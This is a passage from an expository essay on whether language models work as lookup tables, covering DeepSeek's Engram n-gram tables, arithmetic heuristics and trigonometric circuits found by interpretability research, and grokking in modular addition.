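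Engram indexes its tables by n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. At each position in the text, the module takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capitalization. With about 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible runs of three, far too many for each to have its own row. Eight hash functions therefore map each run to one row in each of eight tables. Unrelated runs sometimes share a row in one table, but they are unlikely to share one in all eight. The module joins the vectors from these rows into one vector e, which depends only on the last three tokens.

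The model then compares e with its current internal state h, to which the attention block has already added information from earlier in the text. The comparison gives a number α between 0 and 1, called the gate. Leaving out a small smoothing step, the result is

h′ = h + αWe

where W is a matrix of learned weights. If the retrieved vector fits the context badly, α is close to zero and the retrieval has almost no effect.

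To test the design, Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, on the same text and with the same number of parameters active for each token. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which the feed-forward blocks are divided into many separate parts, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. One model had 72 experts, while the other had 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters saved for Engram tables.

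The tables helped more with reasoning than with recalling facts. Scores rose from 50.9 to 55.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 57.4 to 60.4 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but only from 19.2 to 19.4 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works. The researchers argue that the tables recognize names and stock phrases that the early layers would otherwise have to process, which leaves more layers for everything else. In support, they found that the internal states at layer 5 of the Engram model resembled those at about layer 12 of the comparison model.

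They also varied how smaller models divided their parameters between tables and experts. The models performed best when the tables received about 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. Performance got worse when the tables received more than that, and the researchers write that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime," whereas Block's machine replaces all computation with memory.

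With its tables switched off, the finished model kept only 29 to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage it has just been given. These figures somewhat exaggerate how much factual recall depends on the tables, because the model was trained with them and might have stored more facts elsewhere if it had been trained without them.

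DeepSeek has since used Engram in a released model. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables, which now cover runs of two, three and four tokens, and 552 billion in the rest of the network. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set all the table entries to zero, and the model's score on PopQA fell from 52.4 to 15.6. Its answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. In a milder test, the researchers heavily compressed the tables. Asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the model with intact tables correctly named Anthony Burgess, and the model with compressed tables named Ellen Gilchrist. The gate's value was small at "The" and largest on the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers".

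The gate also depends on context. By the researchers' measure, one entry for "a good" had more than 50 times as much weight in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". So even with a literal table, the rest of the network affects how much a retrieved entry contributes.

A language model can also do without such a table. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that two models in the Metis-1.6 family learned to ignore theirs. After training, the gates were never above 0.0141, and the developers removed the tables at almost no cost. They explain that the layers before the first table already combined neighboring tokens well enough, so that the noisy retrieved vectors did more harm than good. (They still plan a much larger table for the next version, to hold rare facts.)

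### Are language models lookup tables?

Some critics have described whole language models in terms that suggest a lookup table. Yetman quotes Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that to respond coherently to unfamiliar and changing inputs, a language model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs." No finite system can do that, so if the claim is right, language models should break down in unfamiliar conversations. Since they often reply sensibly in such conversations, they must have some other way of producing replies.

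In 2021 Bender and a different group of colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Yetman points out that this could describe either the model's task or its method. The task is to continue a text in a way that fits the statistics of other texts. Nobody disputes that, but it leaves open how a model performs the task. The description makes the model resemble Blockhead only if it refers to the method, with the model drawing its output at random from a stored table of word sequences.

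Millière and Buckner take that comparison seriously because models sometimes repeat their training data. They mention lawsuits, including one by the *New York Times*, that document long passages of copyrighted text in the output of models such as GPT-4. When a model reproduces such a passage, it may be doing something quite close to what Block's machine does. But Millière and Buckner conclude that the models are more than Blockheads, because they can also blend patterns from their training data into new text.

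Yetman's evidence against exact lookup includes an experiment on colors by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model 60 examples that paired a color's numerical code with its name, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. The model might have seen the codes on the web, so the researchers also shifted all the pairings together, which gave every code a wrong name but kept the colors' positions relative to one another. The model did just as well, at 36%, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. A table of ordinary color codes would have been useless for the shifted pairs, though neither score is high.

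A released model now does look things up, but DeepSeek's tables give the critics less support than they might seem to. Block's machine uses the whole conversation so far to find a complete reply, while Engram uses at most four tokens to find a vector. A conversation about a divorce and one about curtains may both end with "do you think?", and the tables return exactly the same vectors for those last words in both. If the model gives suitable replies in both, the rest of the network must produce the difference. Entries retrieved earlier in the conversation also have an effect, but only because attention carries information forward and later layers combine it. *Lngram* (2026), which describes a related design, likewise found that the memory's benefit depends mainly on patterns of two or three units.

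The model looks up the same rows for *The Pianoplayers* whether the judge asks who wrote the book, asks whether an aunt would enjoy it, or only complains about its price. One entry serves many conversations, like the saved name in McDermott's example, and the model still has to select what is relevant and build a reply around it.

An ordinary feed-forward layer is a harder case, because its keys match an internal state that may reflect the whole conversation. It could therefore store a reply to one particular conversation, but Shieber's limit means it could not store a reply to every conversation.

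### Does approximate retrieval change the answer?

Walid Saba and Subbarao Kambhampati have suggested that language models are closer to the program that translates "kitty" than to a multiplication table. Saba speaks of fuzzy hash tables, which group inputs with shared features and link them with similar outputs. This version of the claim is harder to refute because such a table can answer questions that nobody entered into it.

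Yetman replies that approximate retrieval is compatible with his own view that language models work partly with representations. By a representation he means, roughly, an internal state that carries information about some feature and helps the system respond to that feature reliably. The bucket for *chaton* seems to be such a state, because it groups words by the letters they share and the program's answer depends on the grouping. Yetman's reply is a good one against anyone who thinks approximate retrieval doesn't use representations. Block's machine also compares its input with stored items, but each item matches only one conversation history, so no item stands for a feature that several conversations share.

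However, the reply falls well short of showing intelligence in Block's sense. If the buckets count as representations, they represent only spelling. The translator puts both "kitty" and "kitchen" with "kitten" because the words are spelled alike, and nobody would say that it thinks. Yetman does not claim otherwise, and he leaves open whether a language model's representations amount to thoughts or understanding. A critic could therefore accept everything he says about fuzzy hash tables and still deny that language models are intelligent.

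How well a system of buckets performs depends on the features it sorts by. A translator that sorted words by the words that usually appear near them would probably put "kitty" with "kitten" and "kitchen" with "pantry". An input can also go into more than one bucket. If "kitty" goes into dozens of overlapping buckets, and each adds a little to the score of several French words, the total can favor the right word even if many of the buckets would give a wrong answer by themselves.

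## Heuristics: arithmetic by many partial rules

Block also suggested a smaller machine, with a few conversation trees plus a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's, which falls between a complete table and a general problem solver. He thought it might be enough because his main machine never makes mistakes, and no person can match that. People misread sentences and get bored, and some would ramble about whatever a remark reminded them of or spend the hour complaining about the test.

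Each of ELIZA's tricks covers a whole class of remarks. The program ranks its key words in case a remark contains several. It also stores some sentences that contain "my". If a user says that her boyfriend made her come here, and later types something with no key word in it, the program can ask whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. When nothing else applies, it uses a line such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?" Block considers the program totally without intelligence and thinks further tricks might save memory "without making the machine any smarter."

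ELIZA's rules handle sentences that nobody stored, so on Block's view such rules are not enough for intelligence. One rule determines each of ELIZA's replies, but in a neural network many rules can contribute to the same answer. Researchers have studied this most closely in arithmetic. A network could store the answers to arithmetic problems, as in a multiplication table, or learn a general method, like the column addition taught in school.

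### The arithmetic circuit

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated how four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) do arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226", "−", "68" and "=", and the answer had to be a single token. The Llama models have a token for every whole number up to 1,000. Most of the tests used numbers from 0 to 300 and left out problems with negative or very large answers. In these tests, Llama3-8B correctly answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of whole-number divisions. Pythia correctly answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions.

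The researchers used activation patching to find which components contribute to the answer. For example, they replaced one component's activations during a run on "226 − 68 =" with its activations from "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 fell or the probability of 38 rose, the component contributed to the answer. Very few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention block) had much effect. Three of them copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign, where the feed-forward layers do most of the remaining computation. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe could reliably extract the answer only from layer 16 onward.

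To check the resulting circuit, they replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages over many arithmetic prompts. They then compared the score the model gave the right answer with the highest score it gave any token. If N is the ratio of those two scores, the circuit's faithfulness is

F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_full − N_none)

where "none" means that averages replace every component and "full" means the intact model. F was 0.96 on average over the four operations. This does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of the answers right, since a right answer that comes a close second still has a ratio near 1. It does show that the circuit preserves nearly all of the support for the right answer.

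The team then patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, were enough for high faithfulness. That is about 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation, and the sets for different operations overlap only partly.

### Rules that vote

For each important neuron, the researchers plotted how active it was for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots had recognizable patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Another, in layer 30, is active when the two numbers are equal, and it makes the answer 0 more likely. A third makes answers divisible by 8 more likely. Other neurons respond to digit patterns, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to the remainder when a number is divided by some small number.

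These neurons fit the description of feed-forward layers as key-value memories, except that each key matches a class of problems instead of a single problem. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and pass on information for later layers to use. Others respond to the combination of the two and directly raise the scores of suitable answers, but no single rule has to determine the answer alone.

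For 226 − 68, the range neuron favors answers from 150 to 180. Suppose another neuron favors answers ending in 8, because 16 − 8 = 8 after borrowing a ten. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy both rules. A third rule, based on remainders after division by 3, can narrow these to one. Dividing 226 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 68 by 3 leaves 2. The difference must therefore leave the same remainder as 1 − 2 = −1, which is equivalent to a remainder of 2. Of the three candidates, only 158 leaves a remainder of 2.

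The network doesn't have to apply these rules in order or cross out candidates. It can simply add up the votes:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 on division by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 178 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 161 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 98 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

The researchers found the range rule in a neuron, and the other two rules are simplified versions of kinds they found. In the real network, many more neurons contribute to the answer, and their contributions differ in size.

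A computer program matched the neurons to rules. For a rule that covers k problems, the program took the k problems on which a neuron was most active and counted the neuron as following the rule if the rule covered at least 60% of them. By this standard, 91% of the neurons followed at least one rule. The standard is fairly loose, and the researchers drew up the list of possible rules after looking at the plots. They admit that their categories reflect human ideas of what a sensible rule is. This result shows that most of the neurons respond to recognizable classes of problems, but not that each one applies its rule strictly.

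### Why this is not a table of answers

There are 501,501 subtraction problems (1,001 × 1,002 / 2) with whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 and an answer that isn't negative. If each of the 3,200 neurons stored one answer, they would cover fewer than 1% of the problems. Even the range from 0 to 300 has 45,451 such problems.

This comparison rules out a table with one neuron per entry, but superposition lets a network store more items than it has neurons. An answer between 0 and 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so all the answers in a subtraction table take about 5 million bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, they would fit into 1.4 million of Llama3-8B's 8 billion parameters. The evidence that the model does something other than look up answers comes from what its neurons respond to and what happens when researchers remove them.

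In one ablation experiment, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule, then tested the model on 100 problems the rule covered and 100 it did not. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and it usually fell less on the others. If the neurons had stored individual answers, there would be no reason for the errors to be concentrated in one class of problems, such as those whose first number is even. The model still solved most of the covered problems because several unrelated rules support each answer and many neurons miss some of the cases they should respond to.

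In the other experiment, the researchers worked out which rules applied to each problem and removed the neurons that best fitted those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. The researchers could therefore predict from the numbers in a problem which neurons the model needed to solve it.

The errors were harder to explain. Among 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so the errors don't seem to come from having too few rules. But the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer when the model got it wrong. The difference and the sample were both small, so this explains only part of why the method fails.

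The researchers also examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of its training, starting at step 23,000, the earliest with good performance on arithmetic, and ending at step 143,000. The final rules appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, the ones that would survive to the end accounted for 79% of the rules' contribution on average, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. So there was no sign in this period that the rules had replaced some other method. (Another group had reported a bag of heuristics in a network trained on the board game Othello.)

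A rule that worked only for problems written with plus and minus signs would be rather narrow. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Performance varied greatly with the format. Llama-3-8B, for example, solved 97% of the multiplications written as code, 75% of those in symbols and 65% of the word problems. Yet removing one compact set of neurons quickly damaged the answers in all three formats.

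The team then took arithmetic problems that a model solved in one format and got wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The successful run involved the same two numbers, and the neurons are in layers where the answer is already forming, so the repair may partly consist of copying the answer across. The result shows that the same neurons can deliver the answer in every format, but it doesn't show why the original runs failed. The neurons' rules also varied somewhat between formats. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, though many more overlapped partially than chance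 would produce.

### A rough total and a last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found a simpler division of labor. They studied features, patterns of activity that stand for something recognizable, instead of single neurons. Naganna and colleagues describe the result as a coarse path and a fine path.

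The coarse path estimates the total at around 92. The fine path handles the last digits with a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favors answers ending in 5. If the estimate is right to within five, the answer lies between 87 and 97, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a lookup table because it links a particular pair of digits with a result. But it applies to every sum with those last digits, such as 36 + 59 and 216 + 9. The researchers also found it active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a list of references, for example, the year of a journal volume is often the volume number plus a fixed starting year, so if that starting year is 1959, volume 36 came out in 1995. Whole sums stored as they appeared in arithmetic exercises would not help a model predict that date.

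When asked how it got 95, the model's answer is that it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, presents this as a mismatch between the model's account and its method. The model learned to give this explanation from training text, which is full of explanations of how to carry. For Block's question, the explanation is just more behavior, because it would be equally good if a programmer had stored it in the tree. The mistake doesn't show that the model lacks intelligence either, since people also misdescribe how they reached an answer.

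Tianyi Zhou and colleagues had already studied other models in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They reported that feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of a sum, while attention layers mainly work out exact remainders, such as whether the sum is odd or even. Nikankin and colleagues object that those models had received extra training on arithmetic, and that the Fourier features are only part of a more complicated mechanism.

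### Adding numbers on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Nikankin and colleagues. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, two of which Nikankin and colleagues also studied, and argue that all three use an algorithm.

They began with how the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99. Imagine a clock with ten hours. The hand points to 6 for the number 36 and to 9 for 59, so it shows the last digit. A clock with two hours shows whether the number is odd or even. The researchers found codes of this sort with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, along with a component that simply grows with the number. For a number a and a period T, the position of the hand is

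(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

Plotting this position against the part that grows gives a helix, like the thread of a screw. To check that GPT-J uses the code, the researchers fitted a helix and patched the values it predicted into the model. This restored most of the support for the right answer that patching in the real activations restored.

On the ten-hour clock, moving the hand forward 9 hours from 6 adds the two numbers and brings the hand to 5. On the hundred-hour clock, moving it forward 59 hours from 36 brings it to 95. In GPT-J, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer.

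They did not find out exactly how the layers combine the two helices. They suspect that the network uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but they could not isolate the calculation. They also allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. The evidence for the code is therefore stronger than the evidence for the way the network adds with it. The code also described the activations less well when the task was whole-number division or multiplication by 1.5.

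The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active for totals between 240 and 270 must get information about the total from somewhere, but the sorting procedure that Nikankin and colleagues used shows only when a neuron is active, not how that information reached it. Some of their rules may belong to neurons in the later layers that read a sum from the clocks and convert it into a token. A neuron that reads the ten-hour clock would then look like one with a rule about last digits.

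In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions. To answer questions such as which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. The model represents the months as a circle of twelve, but it doesn't count around that circle to find the answer.

The researchers tested this by moving activations between tasks. When they patched the relevant part of the internal state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched from a question about six months after August into an unrelated addition problem, it answered 14, or sometimes 114. For many of the month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the model had calculated the right sum (30) but then converted it to the wrong month.

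In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, do much of the adding for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other feed-forward neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The contributions within each group add up to a direction that gives the position of the hand on a clock with that period.

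Two of the neurons distinguish odd totals from even ones. Without them, the model's predictions shifted from the right answer toward the numbers just above and below it, which have the opposite parity. Each of these neurons follows a partial rule in the sense of Nikankin and colleagues, and together with the rest they form a small adding device that the model uses for several kinds of question.

### When is a bag of rules an algorithm?

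Some collections of partial rules always give the right answer, although Nikankin and colleagues contrast a bag of heuristics with a robust algorithm. By the Chinese remainder theorem, if no two of several divisors share a factor greater than 1, a number's remainders on division by them determine the number up to a multiple of their product. For example, the remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000, because two different numbers with the same three remainders differ by at least 1,001, the product of the divisors.

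With these divisors, the subtraction 226 − 68 looks like this:

| | Divided by 7 | Divided by 11 | Divided by 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 226 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Remainder of 68 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Remainder of the difference | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the first column, 2 − 5 is −3, and adding 7 gives 4. The only number from 0 to 1,000 with the remainders 4, 4 and 2 is 158.

One could build a subtraction device as a bag of 31 rules, one for each possible remainder after division by 7, 11 or 13 (7 + 11 + 13). Each rule is active when the difference must leave its remainder, and it then gives one vote to every number that leaves that remainder. The right answer always gets three votes, and no other number gets more than two. The rules need no fixed order, and each applies to many problems but can't solve any of them alone. To work out the remainders of the differences, the device needs tables with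 339 entries in total (7² + 11² + 13²), compared with 501,501 for a complete subtraction table. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons for all three divisors, though they did not show that Llama3-8B has a complete and reliable set.

The groups of neurons that Feucht and colleagues found don't work quite this way, because their periods have common factors. All of the periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 leave the same remainder when divided by any of them. This fits the finding that patching sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. The sums in questions about months are small, so the model rarely needs to tell the two apart.

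Judging by the voting device, heuristics and algorithms may differ only in degree. Suppose one of its 31 rules is missing, the one for a remainder of 4 on division by 7. Then 158 gets two votes, and so do six other numbers, including 15 and 301. The device can no longer solve roughly a seventh of its problems, but it still gets the others right. Adding a rule about the size of the answer, such as the one for 150 to 180, would break the tie for 158. Removing more rules makes the device worse little by little, and there seems to be no point at which it changes from an algorithm into a heuristic.

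This is a good argument as far as accuracy goes, but a complete set of rules has an all-or-nothing advantage, which is that one can prove it works for every problem in its range, including those nobody has tried. With an incomplete set, one has to find out which problems it gets wrong. A network whose votes are usually large enough may score 97%, but its rules don't guarantee that it will get the next problem right.

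Column addition has the further advantage of working for numbers of any length, given enough paper. It too relies on a stored table, with 100 sums of two digits, and a child who adds 6 and 9 remembers the result just as Claude's feature supplies the 5. But the child also carries the 1 and repeats the process in the next column, using the same 100 sums. The 31 rules stop at 1,000. Adding the divisor 17 would extend them to 17,016, but that would require 17 new rules, which can't be derived from the old ones.

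Claude's method of combining a rough total with a last digit extends even less well to longer numbers. The estimate has to be right to within about five, however long the numbers are. For eight-digit numbers, whose total may exceed 100 million, making an estimate that accurate is almost as hard as doing the sum.

A limit on size can't be the whole difference, since an eight-digit pocket calculator has one too, and we don't say that it lacks an algorithm. The test is whether the same steps would handle longer numbers if the device had more room. Experiments with single-token answers don't reveal this well. Once an answer spans several tokens, the network has to handle carrying in some form. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when a model is trained on addition from scratch, how it splits numbers into tokens determines whether clock-like codes appear. If each token stands for three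 digits, the model has to compute every token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, which pushes it toward such codes. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models solve arithmetic digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues say that models with a token for each digit might give different results. A model that writes out the columns before it answers can use the school method even if it adds single-token numbers by voting.

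So the difference is partly one of degree. How often a set of rules gives the right answer, and how many problems each rule helps with, can vary smoothly. Whether a method guarantees the right answer over a given range, and whether the same steps keep working beyond it, are yes-or-no questions. Llama3-8B's rules for subtraction don't guarantee the right answer, since the model makes mistakes within the tested range. The single-token experiments don't show whether the same steps work beyond that range.

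A partial rule can still be exactly true. An even number minus an even number is always even, so a neuron that uses this fact isn't relying on a correlation that happened to hold in the training text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a skeptical view on which language models have, at best, an array of heuristics based on shallow correlations. That description fits ELIZA, which gives a reply about fathers whenever the word appears, whether or not the user wants to talk about her father, but it doesn't fit this neuron. The neuron may respond unreliably and doesn't determine the answer by itself, but it reflects a fact about subtraction, whereas an entry in Block's table reflects only the reply a programmer thought of for one conversation.

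## Algorithms: computing answers that were never stored

Column addition is a general algorithm, a finite procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a given kind. There are about 10^80 pairs of 40-digit numbers, roughly as many as atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could list all their sums, but column addition can compute any of them.

### One procedure, or a circuit for each size

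An electronic adder is a row of small units that adds binary numbers. Each unit takes in one digit from each number and a carry, produces one digit of the sum, and passes a carry to the next unit. Eight units can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 255. To add longer numbers, an engineer has to attach more units, whereas a person doing column addition can follow the same steps and only needs more paper.

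Computer scientists call a computation uniform if one program handles inputs of every size, and non-uniform if each size may have its own circuit. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) uses this distinction to separate knowing addition from merely computing it. In Choi's account, an adder with a fixed number of units computes sums correctly but doesn't know addition, because a longer sum requires a bigger device.

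This judgment of the adder seems too harsh. Its units are all alike, and one short instruction (connect another unit to the last carry) describes adders of every size. A family of circuits counts as uniform if a single program can design them all, so the adders are uniform. In a non-uniform family, no such program has to exist. Suppose the circuit for size n ignores its input and outputs 1 if the nth program on some standard list eventually stops, and 0 if it runs forever. Each circuit is trivial, yet together they answer a question that Turing proved no program can answer in general. Nobody could build them all, because there is no general method for finding the right digit for each one. Choi describes this kind of hardwiring as the extreme case of memorization.

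### Tables inside algorithms

Algorithms also use lookup tables. Column addition uses a table of 100 sums, and long multiplication uses a table of 100 products. Choi points out that those 100 products, with a few rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits, are enough to compute all 10,000 entries of a table up to 100 × 100, and every larger product too.

A Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer that Turing described in 1936, does nothing without consulting a table. It reads one symbol at a time from a paper tape. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol it reads, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A machine that could read a whole column at once would need only six rows to add binary numbers, working from right to left:

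| Carry coming in | Digits in the column | Digit to write | Carry going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

To add 11 and 3, which are 1011 and 0011 in binary, the machine uses the third row, then the sixth, fourth and second. It writes 0, 1, 1 and 1 from right to left, which gives 1110, or 14.

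One could write Block's tree in the same form: at this point in the tree, if the judge types this, type that and move to this new point. But each point in the tree belongs to only one conversation history, so the machine never uses the same row twice in an hour. In the addition table, the state records only the carry, so the machine is always in one of two states, and a sum with a thousand columns reuses the same six rows. Block's machine finds each finished reply with a single retrieval that depends on the whole conversation, whereas the adding machine makes many small retrievals, each of which depends on a tiny part of the problem and passes on a result that the next one needs. Choi attributes the difference between a lookup table and an algorithm to this kind of reuse.

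A neural network can serve as the small table. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a vision-language model with 0.8 billion parameters to do written arithmetic one step at a time. For addition, the model sees a picture of three cells, one for a carry and two for digits, and gives their sum. An ordinary program writes down the result and shows the model the next column. The model receives nothing else from the earlier steps. The carry cell can be blank or hold a 1, and each digit cell can be blank or hold any of the ten digits, so there are only 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible pictures.

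Mohsenvand tested the model on all 242 cases, and it got every one right. A computer-checked proof shows that getting these right is enough for sums of any length, provided the ordinary program lays out the columns correctly. The network therefore does only what a 242-row table could do, but together with the program it carries out a general algorithm.

In that system people wrote the part that moves from column to column. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small networks to handle the movement as well. They trained the networks on recordings of a program doing school arithmetic on a grid. The recordings included each symbol the program read, each symbol it wrote and each move, but not its internal state, so the networks had to learn an equivalent of the carry. For decimal addition, after training on 250 recordings with numbers of at most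 three digits, the networks could add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Papazov and colleagues also extracted transition tables from trained networks and proved that these tables carry out the same algorithm as the original program. However, the recordings showed the school method move by move, so the networks didn't have to find a method from the answers alone.

### Addition on a circle

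The best understood network that did find an algorithm is a single-layer transformer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves 37. The numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input indicated that 37 comes after 36.

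The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others. For thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), nothing seemed to change. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking, after a word for deep understanding from a Robert Heinlein novel. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

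The finished network places the numbers on circles, much like the clocks that Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported in language models. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let

w = 2πk/113

The number a then sits at the angle wa. The network's first step is itself a small table, which gives each of the 113 numbers a vector containing cos(wa) and sin(wa) for several frequencies. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the values for a and b:

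cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then score every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when c is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, because subtracting a multiple of 113 from the sum removes only whole turns.

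For example, to compute 100 + 50 with k = 14, each unit moves the hand 14/113 of a turn. For 100, the hand makes 12 full turns and stops at 44/113 of a turn, and for 50 it stops at 22/113. Adding these positions gives 66/113, which is where the hand stops for 37. In the first formula, the same step is (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864, the cosine of 66/113 of a turn.

A single frequency barely separates some of the candidates. With k = 14 the hand for 45 stops at 65/113, so 45 scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies. With equal weights, four of the candidates for 100 + 50 would score as follows:

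| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −2.0 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.6 |

Because 113 is prime, no wrong candidate reaches 1 at any of the five frequencies, so only the right answer can total 5. The real network weights the frequencies unequally, but a weighted sum of this form accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores.

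This looks a lot like the bag of 31 rules that subtracts by voting, because the five frequencies together favor the right answer for every possible pair, although none of them determines it alone. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the method used by comparable two-layer networks as majority voting. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats several variants of the method as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem.

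### Separating the stored answers from the procedure

Nanda and colleagues checked their account with ablations. They broke the network's output scores down into frequencies and removed them one at a time. Removing any of the five key frequencies made the results much worse, while removing any other did no harm. When they kept only those five, the network's loss (the penalty that training minimizes) fell by 70%, because the rest of the output had only been adding noise.

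The same technique shows what the network was doing earlier in training. To measure the general procedure by itself, the researchers kept only the five key frequencies. To measure memorization, they removed those five and tested the network on the training pairs. There is no reason for stored answers to depend on five particular frequencies, so removing them should leave most of the stored information intact.

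For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized. It learned the training pairs without using the key frequencies.

The circuit formed between then and about epoch 9,400. Throughout this period, loss stayed very low on the training pairs and high on the rest. But removing the key frequencies hurt the network's answers on the training pairs more and more, so it was increasingly using the general procedure for questions it had been answering from memory. The change would not have been visible in its answers to those questions. The network also did better on new pairs when only the key frequencies were kept, because the stored answers were interfering with a procedure that already worked fairly well.

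During a cleanup phase between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its stored answers and its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which continually pushes the weights toward zero during training. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar.

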